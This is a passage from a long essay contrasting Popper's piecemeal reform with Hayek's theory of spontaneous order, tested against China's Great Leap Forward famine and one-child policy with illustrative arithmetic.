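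Philosophers call this view negative utilitarianism. Ordinary utilitarians aim for the largest total of happiness, counting suffering as a loss. Suppose a scheme would make each of 1,000 contented people one unit happier and each of ten poor people 50 units less happy. The gain is 1,000 units and the loss is 500, so an ordinary utilitarian would approve. Popper would not, because he thought one person's pleasure cannot make up for another's pain.

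The philosopher R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that a ruler who cared only about minimising suffering would have to kill everyone painlessly if he could. Popper's own version avoids this result because he treated minimising suffering as one principle alongside tolerance and resistance to tyranny, not as a complete morality. He meant it as a guide to what governments should attend to first.

Cornelissen's difficulty is more persistent, because people may all recognise misery and still rank its forms differently. Two parties that agree unemployment is an evil can test whether public works reduce it, but they cannot test in the same way whether unemployment matters more than the suffering of prisoners or farm animals.

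Popper also wrote, in *Utopia and Violence*, that "no generation must be sacrificed for the sake of future generations". The suffering a utopian plan imposes is certain and immediate, while its ideal may never be achieved. And if each generation is only a means to the next, planners can tell every generation to wait.

This rule allows a tax for a dam that will mainly benefit the taxpayers' grandchildren, but it forbids ruining people's lives to build one. Popper did not say exactly when a burden becomes a sacrifice. Applied evenly, the rule should also protect later generations. It should forbid a generation from saving money by leaving its mines to leak poison, because that sacrifices its grandchildren for its own comfort.

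### Removing rulers without bloodshed

Trial and error in politics requires some way to overrule the people who conduct the trials. Popper wrote that only democracy provides a framework for "reform without violence". He thought political philosophers since Plato were wrong to ask who should rule, because any answer, whether the wise, the workers or the people, encourages the belief that the right rulers need no restraint. He asked instead how to arrange institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. He called this problem "the control of the controller" (quoted in Cornelissen).

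Popper's test separates governments that citizens can remove without bloodshed, for instance by an election, from those they can remove only by a successful revolution. On this view, democracy is worth having because it lets citizens remove their government peacefully. A democrat therefore has a reason to resist a majority that votes to install a permanent dictator, since the vote would end that ability. If democracy simply meant majority rule, the democrat would have to accept the result.

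The test also requires less of citizens than the ideal of self-government does, because people can notice a policy's bad results even if they could not have designed the policy. Popper took one of the book's mottoes from the Athenian statesman Pericles, who said that only a few may originate a policy but "we are all able to judge it".

But voters judge a government on its whole term of office. If they dismiss it after ten reforms, they show that they disliked the overall result, and the next government has to guess which reforms they objected to. The planner has the same difficulty with the single figure of 3 per cent. Elections let people remove rulers, but finding the faulty policy requires a free press, honest statistics and officials willing to report failures.

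### Marcuse on prophecy and utopia

Popper wrote of an "unholy alliance" between historicism and utopianism. The two seem to conflict, because someone who believes that history will bring socialism anyway has no need to engineer it. Popper explained the alliance by arguing that historicists and utopians both think of society as a single whole, which historicists want to predict and utopians want to rebuild. A prophecy also gives utopians a goal and an excuse for the suffering caused in pursuing it.

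Popper put Plato, who wanted to stop all change, in the same camp as Marx, who hoped for a society without coercion. Marcuse called this a fantastic combination. He objected that Marx had left no blueprint for socialism, only a brief outline of its initial institutions, and had not made central planning its defining feature. He also complained that he often could not tell whom Popper was arguing against.

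Popper and Marcuse disagreed less about blueprints than Marcuse allowed, because Popper had written in *The Open Society* that Marx said almost nothing about how to run a socialist economy. But some Marxists did claim that history could be predicted, as Popper charged. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, reports that the Soviet theorist Nikolai Bukharin thought Marxism could predict the direction of events but not their timing. Another Soviet philosopher, Abram Deborin, credited Marx with an "absolutely new science" that could foresee how history would develop. Jordan found that Popper's definition of historicism fitted the Polish Marxist Adam Schaff perfectly.

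Marcuse also denied that a philosophical idea could explain Stalin's purges. He was probably right that belief in social wholes does not by itself lead anyone to mass murder. But Popper's argument about silenced complaints holds whether or not Stalin had a philosophy, as long as he attempted a reconstruction that hurt millions of people and could not have survived their open opposition. Marcuse added that liberal societies can have totalitarian tendencies too. Popper could accept this, since he considered both economic and political power dangerous.

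Marcuse's objection to the word "utopian" was stronger. Industry had made possible many things that earlier generations dismissed as dreams, and he suspected that people with an interest in the existing order now called real possibilities utopian to discredit them. Popper's arguments do not support that use of the word, because they concern how a government pursues a goal and do not show that any particular goal is out of reach. Marcuse added that the alternative to barbarism might require changing the whole structure of society. Whether Popper had to reject such a change depends on how large a piecemeal reform can be.

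### How large a piece can be

Popper set no upper limit on the scale of piecemeal reform. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, he allowed that a piecemeal engineer might reform a constitution, and that a series of piecemeal reforms might change a society's class structure. He thought that piecemeal reform and the redesign of society as a whole differ in practice less in scale than in caution and readiness for surprises.

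The early Soviet leaders are hard to classify by that standard. In *The Open Society*, Popper described the emergency economy of the Russian civil war as a number of unsuccessful experiments, after which Lenin partly restored private enterprise. He said that neither this retreat nor the later five-year plans had anything to do with Marx's theory of socialism. On this early description, the Bolsheviks were working piecemeal, because they tried something, saw it fail and changed course. Yet they allowed hardly any public criticism, and nobody could vote them out. Readiness to change course is therefore too weak a test. People must also be able to see what a measure did, object to it, and reverse it without unbearable harm. Even a small measure fails this test if it causes a catastrophe that allows no second trial.

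Some reforms work only if everyone adopts them at once. Until 1967, Swedes drove on the left, while their neighbours in Norway and Finland drove on the right. If a fraction *q* of drivers keeps to the right and the rest keep to the left, two drivers who meet at random follow different rules with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). This probability is zero when all drivers follow the same rule and highest, at one half, when they are evenly split. A government that switched its drivers gradually would have to pass through that even split, which is the most dangerous mixture. Sweden switched all its drivers at once, early on Sunday 3 September 1967.

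Piecemeal reform, in Popper's sense, does not have to be gradual. When Sweden switched to driving on the right, everyone had to change at once, but Popper had no reason to object, because the government changed one rule for a definite purpose and left the rest of society alone. Other countries had already shown that driving on the right works, and officials could compare accidents before and after the switch. They could even have switched back, though that would have required new signs and caused more confusion.

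Alexander raises the harder problem of reforms that depend on one another. Suppose a town could close its centre to cars, run more buses, or do both. Closing the centre alone strands people and leaves the town 2 points worse off on some agreed scale. Extra buses alone sit in traffic and leave it 1 point worse off. Both measures together make it 5 points better off. A reformer who tests one measure at a time will reject both and never discover the gain.

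Alexander explains this with a fitness landscape, which the biologist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. Each point on the landscape stands for a set of policies, and its height shows how well a society with those policies does. A reformer who only steps uphill will stop at the top of a nearby hill, which may be far below the highest peak. Alexander concludes that Popper offered a false choice between tackling problems one at a time and rebuilding everything. He recommends "multifaceted" engineering, in which reformers tackle entangled problems together and accept that conditions may get worse before they improve. His examples are Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal in the United States and the reforms of Clement Attlee's government in Britain after the Second World War. Both had enthusiastic public support, and neither tried to rebuild everything at once.

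Popper's definition of piecemeal reform is loose enough to cover the buses and the closed streets together as one measure. The serious disagreement is about going downhill on purpose, which means making conditions worse now to reach a higher peak later. Conditions get worse on the way down whether the plan is working or has failed, so a reformer can't tell which by watching them. He also doesn't know how high the next peak is. The landscape picture gives every society a single height, which assumes the kind of agreed ranking that, as Hayek pointed out, no society has. A leader who asks people to bear hardship now for a higher peak later is asking for the same trust as the planners Popper feared.

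Reformers can reduce this danger by stating beforehand how bad things may get, and for how long, before they will abandon the reforms. They can also design the package so that later governments can remove parts of it. Both of Alexander's examples allowed this. The Supreme Court struck down a central part of the New Deal, the National Industrial Recovery Act, in 1935, and much of the rest continued. British voters removed Attlee's government in 1951, and the Conservatives who replaced it returned most of the steel industry to private owners but kept the National Health Service.

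## Hayek's theory of spontaneous order and his disagreement with Popper, 1945 to 1988

Hayek claimed in 1945 that language and customs raise the same problem as markets, but he did not explain how people come to have useful customs that nobody chose. He worked on an explanation for the next four decades. Its simplest illustration is a footpath, which he had already used in a wartime essay, "Scientism and the Study of Society". People crossing rough country each look for the easiest way. The first walker flattens the grass a little, which makes the same way easier for the next, and after enough crossings they have made a clear track that everyone uses, though none of them intended to. Baker (2008), in *Tracks in the Woods*, finds a whole philosophy of history in this essay.

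*Knowledge and Meliorism in the Evolutionary Theory of F. A. Hayek* (Sabooglu and Langlois, 1995) says Hayek thought the ancient Greeks left a gap when they divided everything into the natural and the artificial. People make a footpath without designing it, so it fits neither group. Hayek put languages and markets in this third category and called them spontaneous orders.

A path that nobody designed can be useful without being the best one. Suppose there are two routes across a moor. The western route takes 25 minutes once a path is worn and the eastern route takes 20, but each takes ten minutes longer while it is overgrown. The first few walkers don't know the ground and happen to go west, where they wear a path. The next walker would need 25 minutes on that path or 30 through the eastern undergrowth, so she goes west too. Everyone after her does the same, although they would all save five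 minutes if the path were in the east.

Hayek thought a bad path could be corrected if someone was free to leave it. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he argued that the freedom of a few people to do something new matters more than the freedom of the many to do something familiar. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, the freedom that most affects my future may be one I never use. Suppose three crossings are enough to wear a path. A postwoman who crosses the moor every day could go east, lose five minutes on each of the first three days, and be ahead after a week. Everyone else could then follow her. This works because she can try the new route alone and lose only her own time, whereas it is dangerous to be the only one who adopts a rule such as driving on the right.

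### Made orders and grown orders

In *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (three volumes, 1973–1979), Hayek contrasted spontaneous orders with organisations. In an organisation, such as an army or a firm, someone arranges people for a purpose. A spontaneous order has no purpose of its own and can be too complex for any mind to survey. Hayek called both of them orders because people in them can form mostly correct expectations about one another, such as a baker's expectation that someone will deliver flour.

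These expectations come true because people follow rules. Most of the rules that interested Hayek are prohibitions, such as those against stealing or breaking a contract. They leave the baker free to decide what to bake, and they don't require her to share a goal with the miller. Hayek noted that some rules would produce no order. If people followed a rule of fleeing whenever they saw one another, for example, they could not form a society.

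Hayek also thought that rules carry knowledge. In *The Constitution of Liberty*, he wrote that civilization lets people benefit from more knowledge than they possess, through customs as well as prices. The preparation of maize is an example, though not one of his. People in Mexico and Central America had long cooked maize with lime or wood ash, which makes its niacin, a vitamin, available to the body, though they knew nothing about vitamins. Europeans adopted the crop without the custom, and many poor people who lived on maize developed pellagra, a disease that can cause dementia and death.

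Hayek allowed that a spontaneous order could rest entirely on rules that somebody had made deliberately. He compared the rule-maker to a chemist, who cannot build a crystal by placing its atoms one by one but can create the conditions in which they arrange themselves. This concession matters for the case against steering because it leaves room for a great deal of deliberate lawmaking.

### Predicting patterns

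Hayek explained what scientists can know about such orders in "The Theory of Complex Phenomena", his contribution to a 1964 volume in honour of Popper. He argued that when very many circumstances affect an outcome, nobody can gather information about them all, so a theory can predict only the general pattern. In a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017), the historian Bruce Caldwell uses the footpath example to show that we can describe how a path will form but usually not where it will form.

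Hayek's main example of a theory of complex phenomena was Darwin's theory of evolution. Biologists cannot use it to predict which species will appear next, but it does rule some things out, and they would have to abandon it if horses began giving birth to foals with wings. Popper wanted theories that observations could easily refute. Hayek replied that theories of complex phenomena rule out less, and that scientists have to accept this if they want to study such phenomena at all.

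Hayek thought that lawmakers could foresee the kind of order their rules would produce, but that planners who wanted particular results would need knowledge that nobody has. Similarly, a park warden who knows how paths form can fence off an eroding slope and expect walkers to wear a track around it, without knowing where the track will go. To make the track pass a particular tree, she would need much more detailed knowledge or a longer fence.

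But a pattern prediction can be too vague to guide anyone. "If you leave the market alone, people will adjust" is nearly always true, but you can't tell from it whether they will find new jobs or emigrate. Even a government that decides not to intervene relies on a prediction that the pattern will be tolerable.

### Competition as a way of finding things out

In 1945 Hayek wrote mostly about knowledge that people already had, such as the shipper's knowledge of half-empty steamers. He went further in a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), in which he described competition as a way of discovering facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused. He remarked that it would be absurd to hold a sporting contest if we knew the winner in advance, and that economists made the same mistake when they assumed that firms already knew all the relevant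 facts about costs and customers.

In April 1956, for instance, the American trucking businessman Malcom McLean shipped 58 metal containers from Newark to Houston. Cranes could move each container between lorry and ship without anyone unpacking it. McLean hoped to save money on loading, but he could not know how many manufacturers would later move production overseas because shipping had become cheap. The manufacturers did not know either, because nobody had yet offered them the choice. A ministry could have questioned every shipper and docker in America in 1955 without finding out, because part of the answer did not exist until firms could use containers.

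A state shipping monopoly could have tried containers too. Hayek expected less from a monopoly because only its managers' knowledge would count. An outsider such as McLean would have had to persuade them first, just as the engineer would have had to persuade Lange's board. Hayek stressed that competition works by disappointing people's expectations. In this case, the losses fell on the dockers and port owners who had relied on the old methods.

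Hayek used the word "catallaxy" for the market order because "economy" suggested a household or firm that ranks its needs and meets the most important first. A market has no such ranking, and Hayek admitted that it often satisfies less important wants before more important ones. He thought this was a major reason people rebel against it. He compared the market to a game of skill and luck in which the rules increase the total winnings but leave each player's share partly to chance.

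Hayek admitted a weakness in the argument. If nobody knows the facts that competition is supposed to discover, nobody can measure how many of them it missed. He thought the only possible test was to compare societies that rely on competition with those that don't, and he believed the history of civilization had already answered the question in favor of competition. The comparison is useful, but these societies also differ in their wars, laws, climates and schools, so it cannot show how much of the difference in their results is due to competition. Popper's planner has the same problem when he makes ten reforms at once and cannot tell which of them worked.

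Witt (2013), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, reappraises Hayek's claims that competition makes the best use of dispersed knowledge and that it creates new knowledge through innovation. The results may not always be welcome, because firms discover whatever is profitable. Cigarette makers, for example, competed successfully to find blends and advertisements that attracted more smokers, but they had no similar incentive to find out how many of their customers smoking would kill.

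### How rules spread

Competition among firms takes place under rules about property and contracts, so Hayek needed another explanation for the rules themselves. He found it in cultural evolution, which he treated most fully in his last book, *The Fatal Conceit* (1988). People try different ways of solving a problem, and the successful ones spread. Unlike genes, customs can pass between people who aren't related, so they can change within a generation.

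According to Sabooglu and Langlois, the economist Viktor Vanberg objected in 1986 that Hayek had combined two incompatible accounts of this process. Hayek sometimes wrote that individuals copy neighbours who have prospered. Elsewhere he wrote that a rule spreads because the groups that follow it have more children and attract more outsiders, even if no member understands why. These accounts conflict when a rule helps the group but leaves the person who obeys it worse off, as keeping a promise to a stranger often does.

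An invented model shows how such a rule could spread anyway. Suppose a fraction *q* of a group keeps its promises. Over a generation, each promise-keeper has 1 + *q* successors on average, counting both births and newcomers, because everyone does better in a more honest group. Each cheat has 1.1 + *q*, because he benefits from the same trust without giving anything up to keep promises. Two groups of 100 people then change as follows.

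| | Promise-keepers before | Total after | Promise-keepers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More honest group | 80 of 100 (80%) | 182 | 144 (79%) |
| Less honest group | 20 of 100 (20%) | 128 | 24 (19%) |
| Both together | 100 of 200 (50%) | 310 | 168 (54%) |

Promise-keepers lose share to cheats within each group, yet their share of the whole population rises because the more honest group grows faster. But if the groups stay separate and nothing else changes, cheats will eventually take over even the more honest one. Something has to restrain them, such as courts, gossip or religion. Hayek gave religion this role in *The Fatal Conceit*, suggesting that believers kept following useful rules long enough for their groups to benefit, whether or not their beliefs were true.

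Vanberg had found a missing step, and religion could supply it in some cases. But Hayek did not measure how often groups with better rules displaced others, or how much of their growth came from the rules rather than from fertile land or better weapons. The process also requires many groups with different rules, so it weakens as ways of life around the world become more alike. The economist Robin Hanson has since developed this worry.

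### What follows from ignorance

Popper accepted much of this. He wrote in *The Poverty of Historicism* that people had designed only a minority of social institutions and that most had simply grown. He later used almost the same illustration as Hayek, a jungle track that animals make on their way to water. The independent scholar Brian Gladish reports in *The Society Most Conducive to Problem Solving* that Hayek said he agreed with Popper more than with anybody else on philosophical matters.

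Popper and Hayek disagreed about what people should do when an institution that developed without design seems to be working badly. Popper favored trying reforms piecemeal because we don't know which ones will help. Hayek thought we should be slow to replace an old rule because we cannot know what it is doing for us.

The history of pellagra gives some support to both Hayek and Popper. The people who adopted maize without lime discarded a step whose purpose they could not see, and suffered for it, as Hayek would have expected. But deliberate research revealed the cause. The American doctor Joseph Goldberger showed in the 1910s, by changing what people in orphanages and a prison ate, that poor diet caused the disease. In the 1940s the United States required bakers to add niacin to white bread. Goldberger and the government could do this without first reconstructing the whole history of Mexican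 cooking.

Sabooglu and Langlois trace Hayek's caution to his theory of the mind. He held that any device for classifying things must be more complex than the things it classifies, so a mind can never fully explain itself. He also held that reason developed within traditions and depends on them, so we cannot step outside our traditions and judge them all at once. The economist Roger Koppl adds a related difficulty in *Scheall on the Epistemic Limits of Policy* (2021), a discussion of a book by the philosopher Scott Scheall. People can deliberate only about things they know something about, so ignorance limits which policies a government can even consider.

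The philosopher Martin De Vlieghere replied in 1994 that inventors face the same limits and still succeed. No engineer could rebuild all of modern industry from memory, but an engineer can still improve a pump. He argued that reformers can likewise improve one institution without understanding how all the others arose. Sabooglu and Langlois answer that Hayek worried mainly about replacing grown institutions with designed ones. They add that the knowledge in a grown institution is partly tacit, so reformers cannot write it down and transfer it to a designed one.

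That is a good reason not to abolish an institution because of a theory about what it does. It is a weaker reason against a small trial, because people can notice that a change has made them worse off without being able to say what knowledge the old rule contained. Hayek seems to have agreed. In a note to *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, he explained that he disliked Popper's word "engineering" because it suggested rebuilding something from complete knowledge. He wrote that useful reform was an experimental attempt to improve some parts without fully understanding the whole, which is essentially what De Vlieghere argued for.

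Kerstenetzky therefore has the stronger argument when she finds Popper's position more coherent. If we don't know what will happen when a government changes a rule, we often don't know what will happen if it keeps the rule either, because other conditions are changing. Hayek's best reply is that an old rule, unlike a new one, has at least passed some tests. The size of this advantage depends on how closely present conditions resemble those in which people tested the rule. For example, a custom of having eight children may have served a village well when half of them died young, but may not once most survive.

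### Who can learn from a reform

Popper's social experiments are useless if nobody can interpret the results, and Gladish uses Popper's own theory of knowledge to argue that governments are bad at interpreting them. Popper wanted people to propose different solutions freely, criticise them, and be able to change course, and Gladish thinks markets meet these conditions better than governments do. Popper had written that a man who opens a new shop is carrying out a social experiment on a small scale. Gladish regrets that Hayek attacked Popper's interventionism instead of encouraging him to develop this remark.

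Gladish gave his reasons more briefly in a blog post, *In Defense of Karl Popper and Piecemeal Social Engineering* (2012). Officials risk other people's money, and they can't use profit or loss to judge whether a programme is worth its cost. They also impose one experiment on everybody, so there is nothing to compare it with. A shopkeeper risks her own money or her investors', soon finds out whether customers want what she sells, and competes with others who are trying something different.

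His last complaint against governments is only sometimes true. American states, for example, can adopt different policies and compare them. His point about profit is stronger, but profit reflects only what paying customers want, and markets cannot test every rule they depend on. When a legislature decides whether the owners of a bankrupt company must pay its debts with their own money, it sets terms on which firms compete. It may allow several legal forms and let investors choose among them, but it still has to decide how each form may affect creditors and injured outsiders, and that decision is unavoidably a public experiment.

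In 2005 the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman raised a deeper doubt about Popper's assumption that citizens could recognise social problems and judge whether a policy had solved them. He argued that most people know little about politics, and that even those who follow it can't judge a policy from the facts alone, because they have to work out what would have happened without it. Tenants under rent control can see that their rent is low, but nobody can see the flats that developers would otherwise have built. Friedman thought Hayek had missed this too, because he recognised that the public could not manage piecemeal regulation of the economy but did not trace the difficulty to ignorance of economic theory.

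This is a serious problem for Popper's claim that everyone can judge a policy even if only a few can devise one. Popper could reply that voters need not work out the effects themselves if officials first try a measure in some districts and publish the results. Econlib's *Fine Tuning Policy* compares piecemeal engineering to the refinement of the Porsche 911 over half a century. It argues that the method works only when reformers get accurate feedback and have a reason to respond to it, and that this combination is rare in social policy.

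Friedman's argument is also a problem for people who prefer to leave things alone, because voters cannot identify the effects of forgoing a reform either. If they repeal rent control and rents rise, they still need a theory to decide whether the repeal was a mistake.

### Is a surviving rule a good rule?

Chinese families bound the feet of young girls for centuries, and the custom left many of them barely able to walk. It lasted partly because each family feared that a daughter with natural feet would not find a husband. Like the walkers on the moor, each family had a reason to do what the others did. The custom's long survival shows only that families could not easily give it up on their own.

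Hayek wrote in *The Fatal Conceit* that he did not consider the products of group selection necessarily good, just as he did not think cockroaches had moral value because they had survived. But he also described cultural evolution as progress, and in places he measured its success by population growth. A rule can pass that test even if it makes its followers miserable, as long as their numbers grow. Slavery, for example, sometimes helped societies grow at the expense of their neighbours.

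A rule's survival is better treated as limited evidence in its favor. It counts for more when people could have chosen another rule and when those the rule hurt could leave or complain. The survival of a contract law that merchants keep choosing over several rivals is therefore stronger evidence than the survival of foot-binding, in which the girls had no say.

The economist James Buchanan won the Nobel Prize in 1986 for his work on constitutions and political decisions. He accepted that unplanned exchange within good rules can benefit everyone, but denied that unplanned evolution can be trusted to produce good rules. Both parties to a trade normally expect to gain, but many people who live under a legal rule never agreed to it.

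In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek answered the charge that he worshipped whatever had evolved. He wrote that law which has grown from judges' decisions may contain very bad rules, and that legislators should then correct it. He explained that such rules arose because judges had long come from the same class as landlords, employers and creditors, and took that class's view of what was fair. But legislators need some standard for correcting the law.

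Vanberg complained that Hayek never said which rules produce a beneficial order. Sabooglu and Langlois think he could not have done so without contradicting himself, because he would have had to rely on the reason he distrusted to list good rules. Their claim is too strong, because Hayek did offer a standard in the 1968 lecture. He proposed creating conditions in which a person chosen at random would have the best prospects of achieving his aims. This standard fits his view that lawmakers cannot know who will benefit from a rule.

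Hayek's standard is also incomplete. Suppose that under one set of rules everyone has a 60 per cent chance of carrying out their plans. Under another, 90 per cent of people have a 70 per cent chance and the rest have a 5 per cent chance. A randomly chosen person's chance under the second set is 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 5, or 63.5 per cent. The second set does better by Hayek's standard, although it leaves a tenth of the population with little chance of carrying out their plans. Hayek would reject a law that singled out these people, since he insisted that rules apply to everyone equally. But an equal rule can have much the same effect, for example if courts enforce only contracts written in the majority's language.

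The philosopher John Gray, who later became a severe critic of Hayek, defended him in *F. A. Hayek and the Rebirth of Classical Liberalism* against the charge that Hayek demanded blind submission to any unplanned result. Gray treated spontaneous order as a value-free idea that explains how orders arise without praising them. This is probably the most defensible reading, and it means that calling an order spontaneous is not a reason to favor it. For example, shopkeepers and the gangsters who extort money from them may settle into a stable pattern, but the fact that nobody designed it gives the police no reason to preserve it.

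### Hayek's constitution

Although Hayek distrusted design, he drew up detailed designs himself. In 1976 he proposed that private banks issue competing currencies in place of national money. In the last volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, he designed a constitution with two elected chambers. A Governmental Assembly, chosen in ordinary party elections, would run public services. A Legislative Assembly would make only general rules, which the Governmental Assembly would have to obey. Citizens would vote for the Legislative Assembly once in their lives, in the year they turned 45, and would choose people of their own age to serve for fifteen years, so a fifteenth of its members would change each year.

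The British philosopher Michael Oakeshott had anticipated the difficulty in 1947, when he wrote of *The Road to Serfdom* that "a plan to resist all planning may be better than its opposite" but belongs to the same style of politics. He thought Hayek had turned the habits of a free society into a doctrine, as the planners had done with theirs.

Hayek's best reply is that his constitution would fix rules but leave people free to pursue whatever they liked within them. He also said he did not want countries with well-established constitutions to adopt it. His reply answers the charge that he was steering society in the sense he condemned, but it does not show that he knew enough to design a constitution. The effects of new political institutions are at least as hard to foresee as those of a new tax.

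The design does rather badly on Popper's test of whether citizens can remove their rulers peacefully. Voters who disliked what the Legislative Assembly was doing would need eight years to replace a majority of its members, and anyone over 45 could no longer vote for its members at all. Hayek wanted this delay because he thought that legislators who must keep winning elections give favours to particular groups in exchange for votes. But if the Assembly made a bad rule, the delay would also make it slower to correct.

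## What large plans and small trials achieved in practice, 1958 to 2015

Popper and Hayek took most of their examples from Europe. China provides another test of their objections because, within thirty years, the same ruling party tried to rebuild a whole society at once, planned its population a century ahead, and reformed its economy through local trials.

### False harvests, 1958 to 1961

In 1958 Mao Zedong, chairman of the Chinese Communist Party, launched the Great Leap Forward to turn China from a poor farming country into an industrial power within a few years. Officials merged some 740,000 farming cooperatives into about 26,000 communes, banned private farming, and took millions of people out of the fields to build dams and make steel in small furnaces. The campaign fit Popper's account of utopian engineering, in which planners try to remake a whole society at once.

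Local leaders had strong reasons to report success. The party had punished hundreds of thousands of people as "rightists" since 1957. According to the encyclopedia article *Great Leap Forward*, officials who feared the same fate competed to meet quotas based on Mao's exaggerated claims. Their reports went from village to commune, county, prefecture and province before reaching Beijing, so small exaggerations at each level could add up to a large one. If officials at each of these five levels added 13 per cent, a real harvest of 200 million tonnes would be reported as 368 million.

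In December 1958 the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee reported a harvest of 375 million tonnes, about twice the 185 million of 1957, as the historian Bevin Alexander recounts in *The Great Famine*. The leaders believed the figure and had no independent one to compare it with, because the upheaval of the Great Leap Forward had wrecked the government's statistical service. Official figures published two decades later put the 1958 harvest at 200 million tonnes.

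The false figures made the shortage worse. The state used them to decide how much grain to take from each area, so it took grain that was not surplus. In 1959 planners reduced the area sown with grain, and the country exported about 4 million tonnes while its harvest fell to 170 million tonnes.

The leaders had a chance to correct the mistake at a party conference in Lushan in July 1959. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a private letter about the exaggerated reports and the waste. Mao circulated the letter, dismissed Peng, and began another campaign against rightists. After that, according to *Great Leap Forward*, officials misreported more and collected grain more harshly, even as output fell. The 1960 harvest was about 144 million tonnes. Beijing did not begin a general retreat until late that year, when it lowered the quotas, let families farm small plots again, and arranged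 to import grain.

Estimates of the death toll range from 15 to 55 million. Among demographers, Ansley Coale estimated 16.5 million and Judith Banister 30 million. The estimates differ because many deaths went unrecorded and because researchers must also estimate how many people would have died in normal years.

Even honest reports might not have prevented the famine. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61*, an economics working paper, finds that China produced almost three times as much food in 1959 as its people needed to survive, and that regions that produced more per person had higher death rates. Its explanation is that a central planner could not easily collect and respond to new information when harvests fell.

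An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Two counties need 200 kilos of grain per person to survive, and the state plans to leave each of them 250. It expects the fertile county to grow 500 kilos per person and the poor one 300, so it sets quotas of 250 and 50. Both harvests come in 15 per cent low. The fertile county grows 425 kilos, hands over 250 and keeps 175, which is too little to live on. The poor county grows 255, hands over 50 and keeps 205. People in the fertile county starve even though the two counties together grew far more than they needed.

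Meng et al. (2015) acknowledge in *Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* that misreported data could bias their estimates. If the estimates are right, Hayek's point about slow information explains why the quotas were wrong. Popper's point about silenced complaints explains why the state kept collecting them for so long, since an official who could safely report hunger might have got the grain sent back within weeks.

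### A missile scientist plans the population

After Mao died in 1976, China's new leaders wanted to base policy on science, and on population they listened to Song Jian, a missile scientist who had studied cybernetics, the theory of controlling systems, in Moscow. He was a protégé of Mao's trusted science adviser, Qian Xuesen, according to UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010). In 1975 Song visited a Dutch university, where he met the mathematician Geert Jan Olsder. The Chinese-language news site Wenxuecity (2024) reports that Olsder had applied mathematical models to birth rates after reading warnings that the world would run short of resources. In *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One‐Child Policy*, the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh (2003) concluded that the one-child policy's core ideas came from Western science, although Americans usually saw it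 as the product of a repressive communist regime.

An engineer guiding a missile calculates where it will go, compares that with the target, and adjusts the controls. Song's group treated the population in the same way, with births per woman as the control. Greenhalgh told Marketplace (2010) that the formulas were identical and only the inputs changed. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) gives the target as a population of 700 million or less in about 2080. Song calculated that the population would be 4.26 billion by then if every woman had three children.

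That number comes from compound growth. If women have three children each, roughly half of them girls, and nearly all survive, each generation is about 1.4 times as large as the one before. A century contains about 3.7 generations of 27 years, so the population grows by a factor of 1.4 to the power of 3.7, or about 3.5. China already had nearly a billion people, and many were too young to have started families, which adds further growth and takes the total past 4 billion.

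An error in the assumed birth rate compounds too. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2018) report in *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?* that Song took the figure of three from a 1975 survey, and that better data later put that year's rate at about 3.6. Song and a co-author said in a footnote that the difference had no effect on the projection. But if women kept having 3.6 children for a century, the final population would be about twice as large, because 1.2 to the power of 3.7 is nearly 2.

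China's fertility rate was in fact falling fast, from 5.81 children per woman in 1970 to 2.72 in 1978 (Gu and Cai 2011). The alarming projection held the rate at three for a century, though it was already lower. Song's arithmetic was sound as a conditional prediction, the kind Popper accepted: if women kept having three children each, the population would grow enormously. The mistake was to treat this as a forecast of what would happen without drastic controls. Fertility rates, unlike a missile's path, depend on how people live, and people who move to cities or learn to read usually have fewer children.

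Greenhalgh argued in *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) that Song convinced China's leaders they had no choice but to limit nearly every couple to one child. Whyte and his co-authors point out that the leaders were already considering such a limit in 1978, before they saw his projections. Olsder also thinks China would have adopted some population policy without Song, though perhaps later. Song's projections probably influenced how strict the policy was more than whether China had one.

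On 25 September 1980 the Chinese Communist Party published an open letter asking its members to limit their families, and the request soon became compulsory for most people. Liang Zhongtang, a critic of the policy, had argued in key meetings that many rural families would find it unthinkable to have only one child. The government used force to overcome their resistance. Whyte and his co-authors report that doctors in China performed 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations in 1983 alone. From 1984 the government let most rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl.

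### How many births did the policy prevent?

Miao reports in *China's population falls for fourth straight year* that China had 1.405 billion people at the end of 2025, after four years of decline. That is far below the path to 4.26 billion that Song projected, but his projection assumed no policy, so the gap doesn't show whether he was right. Judging that requires an estimate of how many children people would have had without the policy.

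Chinese officials said the one-child policy had prevented 400 million births. Whyte and his co-authors traced this claim to a study sponsored by the government's own birth-planning commission. The researchers drew a straight line through China's birth rates from 1950 to 1970, extended it to 1998, and counted the difference between the line and the actual rates as births prevented, which came to 338 million. Officials later raised the number to 400 million and moved the starting date from 1970 to 1980, so that the policy got all the credit.

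The extended line gave 28.4 births per thousand people in 1998, which was much too high. Whyte and his co-authors looked at 16 countries whose birth rates had been close to China's in 1970 and found that their average had dropped to about 22 by 1998, without compulsory limits. They also found that at least 70 per cent of the fall in Chinese fertility since 1970 came before the one-child policy. But that earlier fall was not voluntary. In the 1970s officials already set limits of two or three children, kept records of women's menstrual cycles, and pressed women with unauthorised pregnancies to have abortions.

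The demographer Daniel Goodkind defended the large numbers in *Formal comment on "Assessing the impact of the 'one-child policy' in China"* (2019), arguing that China's population would now be over half a billion larger without any birth limits since 1970. He attributed much of the difference to the one-child rule, because he thought births would have risen after 1979 without it. Women who had been unable to have the children they wanted in the 1970s might have had them later, and farmers who lost the support of the communes needed children to look after them in old age.

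Goodkind told Science that he assumed fertility would have jumped from 2.8 to 4.0 children per woman in a single year. Wang and colleagues calculated that his results required a jump to 4.6, which they called absurd. During the baby boom, the American rate rose by less than half a child per woman from 1945 to 1946.

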